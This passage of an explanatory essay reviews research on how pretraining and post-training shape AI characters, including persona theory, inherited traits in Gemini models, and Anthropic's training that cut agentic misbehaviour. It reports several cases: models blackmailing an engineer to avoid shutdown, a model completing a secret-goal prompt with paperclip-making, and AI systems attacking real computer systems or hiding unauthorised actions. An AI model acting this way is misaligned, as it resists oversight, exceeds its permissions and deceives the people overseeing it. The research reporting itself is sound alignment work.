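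When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest. A base model might well do the same, so Claude evidently still does ordinary text prediction outside the chat format.

In the other case, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task: a probability problem for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. Claude continued the user's unfinished sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across many variants, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the model's prediction about a coin even in a sentence written by the user. A mask that covered only the Assistant's replies would not have changed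 that prediction, though a traditional shoggoth with preferences of its own could also explain the result. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes.

Critics think persona theory is too reassuring. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can fairly easily select for human concepts such as "helpful", but calls the theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. A related criticism concerns goals that training leaves unspecified. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing its secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, a standard example in discussions of rogue AI. They attribute this to AI characters in the pretraining data. The critics reply that developers who rely on pretraining to fill in the good parts of a character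 can't dismiss the bad parts.

That objection counts more against relying on persona selection to make AI safe than against persona selection as a description of models. Marks and colleagues propose adding better AI role models to the training data for this reason. The more serious challenge is that models are moving away from their pretraining text as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch learned to pursue goals skillfully without any human characters to imitate, so a heavily trained language model may not keep working through personas. Marks and colleagues agree that larger-scale post-training could weaken their theory, but say they saw no sign of this during 2025.

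### Inherited traits in Gemini

Emergent misalignment comes from training on artificial datasets, but in June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a production system. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The scores were very similar on refusals, ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks and several other tests. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits therefore seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning adding little. The team limits this claim to current Gemini models.

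In a second report, Google DeepMind found that removing the offending fine-tuning examples often fails to remove a bad trait. The report examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was really 2026, using blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion after being told repeatedly that it was wrong.

The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and varied which model had written the answers. The fine-tuned model still doubted the date and blackmailed when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it mostly did neither when trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other models. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended much less on which model had written the answers, so these traits did not transfer together as a single Gemini personality.

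The team next looked for the responsible examples. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern for blackmail was the same with 540 prompts that had led to role-play. The team thinks Gemini's readiness to blackmail comes from role-play.

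Replacing answers teaches the model another way to behave, while deleting them leaves it to learn from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. It might infer a whole character from those answers, or pick up the trait from mild cases that the filter missed. The team couldn't tell which. OLMo is a poor standard for blackmail because it rarely notices the opportunity, but Gemini trained on OLMo's answers blackmailed less even when it did notice.

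These results complicate the separability claim, because a trait can depend heavily on one small group of examples and still persist when those examples are removed. The first report may also understate the role of reinforcement learning. If the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers acquired a trait through reinforcement learning, its successor could inherit that trait from the answers alone.

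### What carried over in Claude

Good behaviour has often been harder to spread. The best evidence from production models comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They began with tests in which Claude acts as an agent with a goal and can achieve it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

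Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tool use. In an unfamiliar agentic setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This is consistent with the idea that training improved the Claude character while leaving the model's wider expectations of AIs mostly unchanged.

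They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and averaged the results of three such tests:

| Further training | Amount of data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, where the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
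| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, given that the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons to the answers helped much more. The advice data did as well as the largest set with 1/28 as much text, even though in its examples a user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. The quality of the advice was critical. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

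The advice-trained model also did best on a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the tests had reduced misbehavior on the tests but had not improved audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the material wasn't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller model, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so it conflicted little with the earlier lessons. The benefits were much less general in OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining, where the later training focused on reasoning.

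### How training can spread widely and generalise poorly

Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also pointed to recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

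The apparent contrast with emergent misalignment comes partly from the standard applied. Training that spreads unevenly looks broad when the concern is harm, but narrow when the model needs to be reliable everywhere. A model that gives malicious answers to 40% of unrelated questions counts as broadly misaligned, even though its other answers are acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved well in 85% of the tests after the first kind of training, and that counts as a failure.

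The examples also differ in how much they reveal about a character. A competent, well-meaning programmer rarely puts security holes into code without being asked, so insecure code is strong evidence that its writer is incompetent or ill-intentioned. Declining to blackmail an engineer is much weaker evidence of good character, because a cautious schemer would also decline, as would a character that never noticed the opportunity. By the earlier calculation, if a principled character declines 99% of the time and an unprincipled one 90%, each example multiplies the odds that the character is principled by only 1.1. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong distinguishes the two better, which may be why training on answers with reasons worked so well in Claude. The first training set probably also had less effect because it consisted of Claude's own good answers, and training a model on text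 it would already write tends to change it very little.

Quick re-alignment is consistent with this, because GPT-4o already had a well-developed helpful character and 120 examples were enough to restore it. Extending that character to situations that training never covered is harder, and the model may have a more familiar character available for those situations, such as the scheming computer from science fiction.

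*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct support for this mixed picture. Emergent misalignment was broad but varied a lot from question to question. The activations that a question produced before the narrow fine-tuning, in either the pretrained or the instruct model, partly predicted how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions. How far the harm spreads to a given question therefore depends partly on what the model learned in earlier training.
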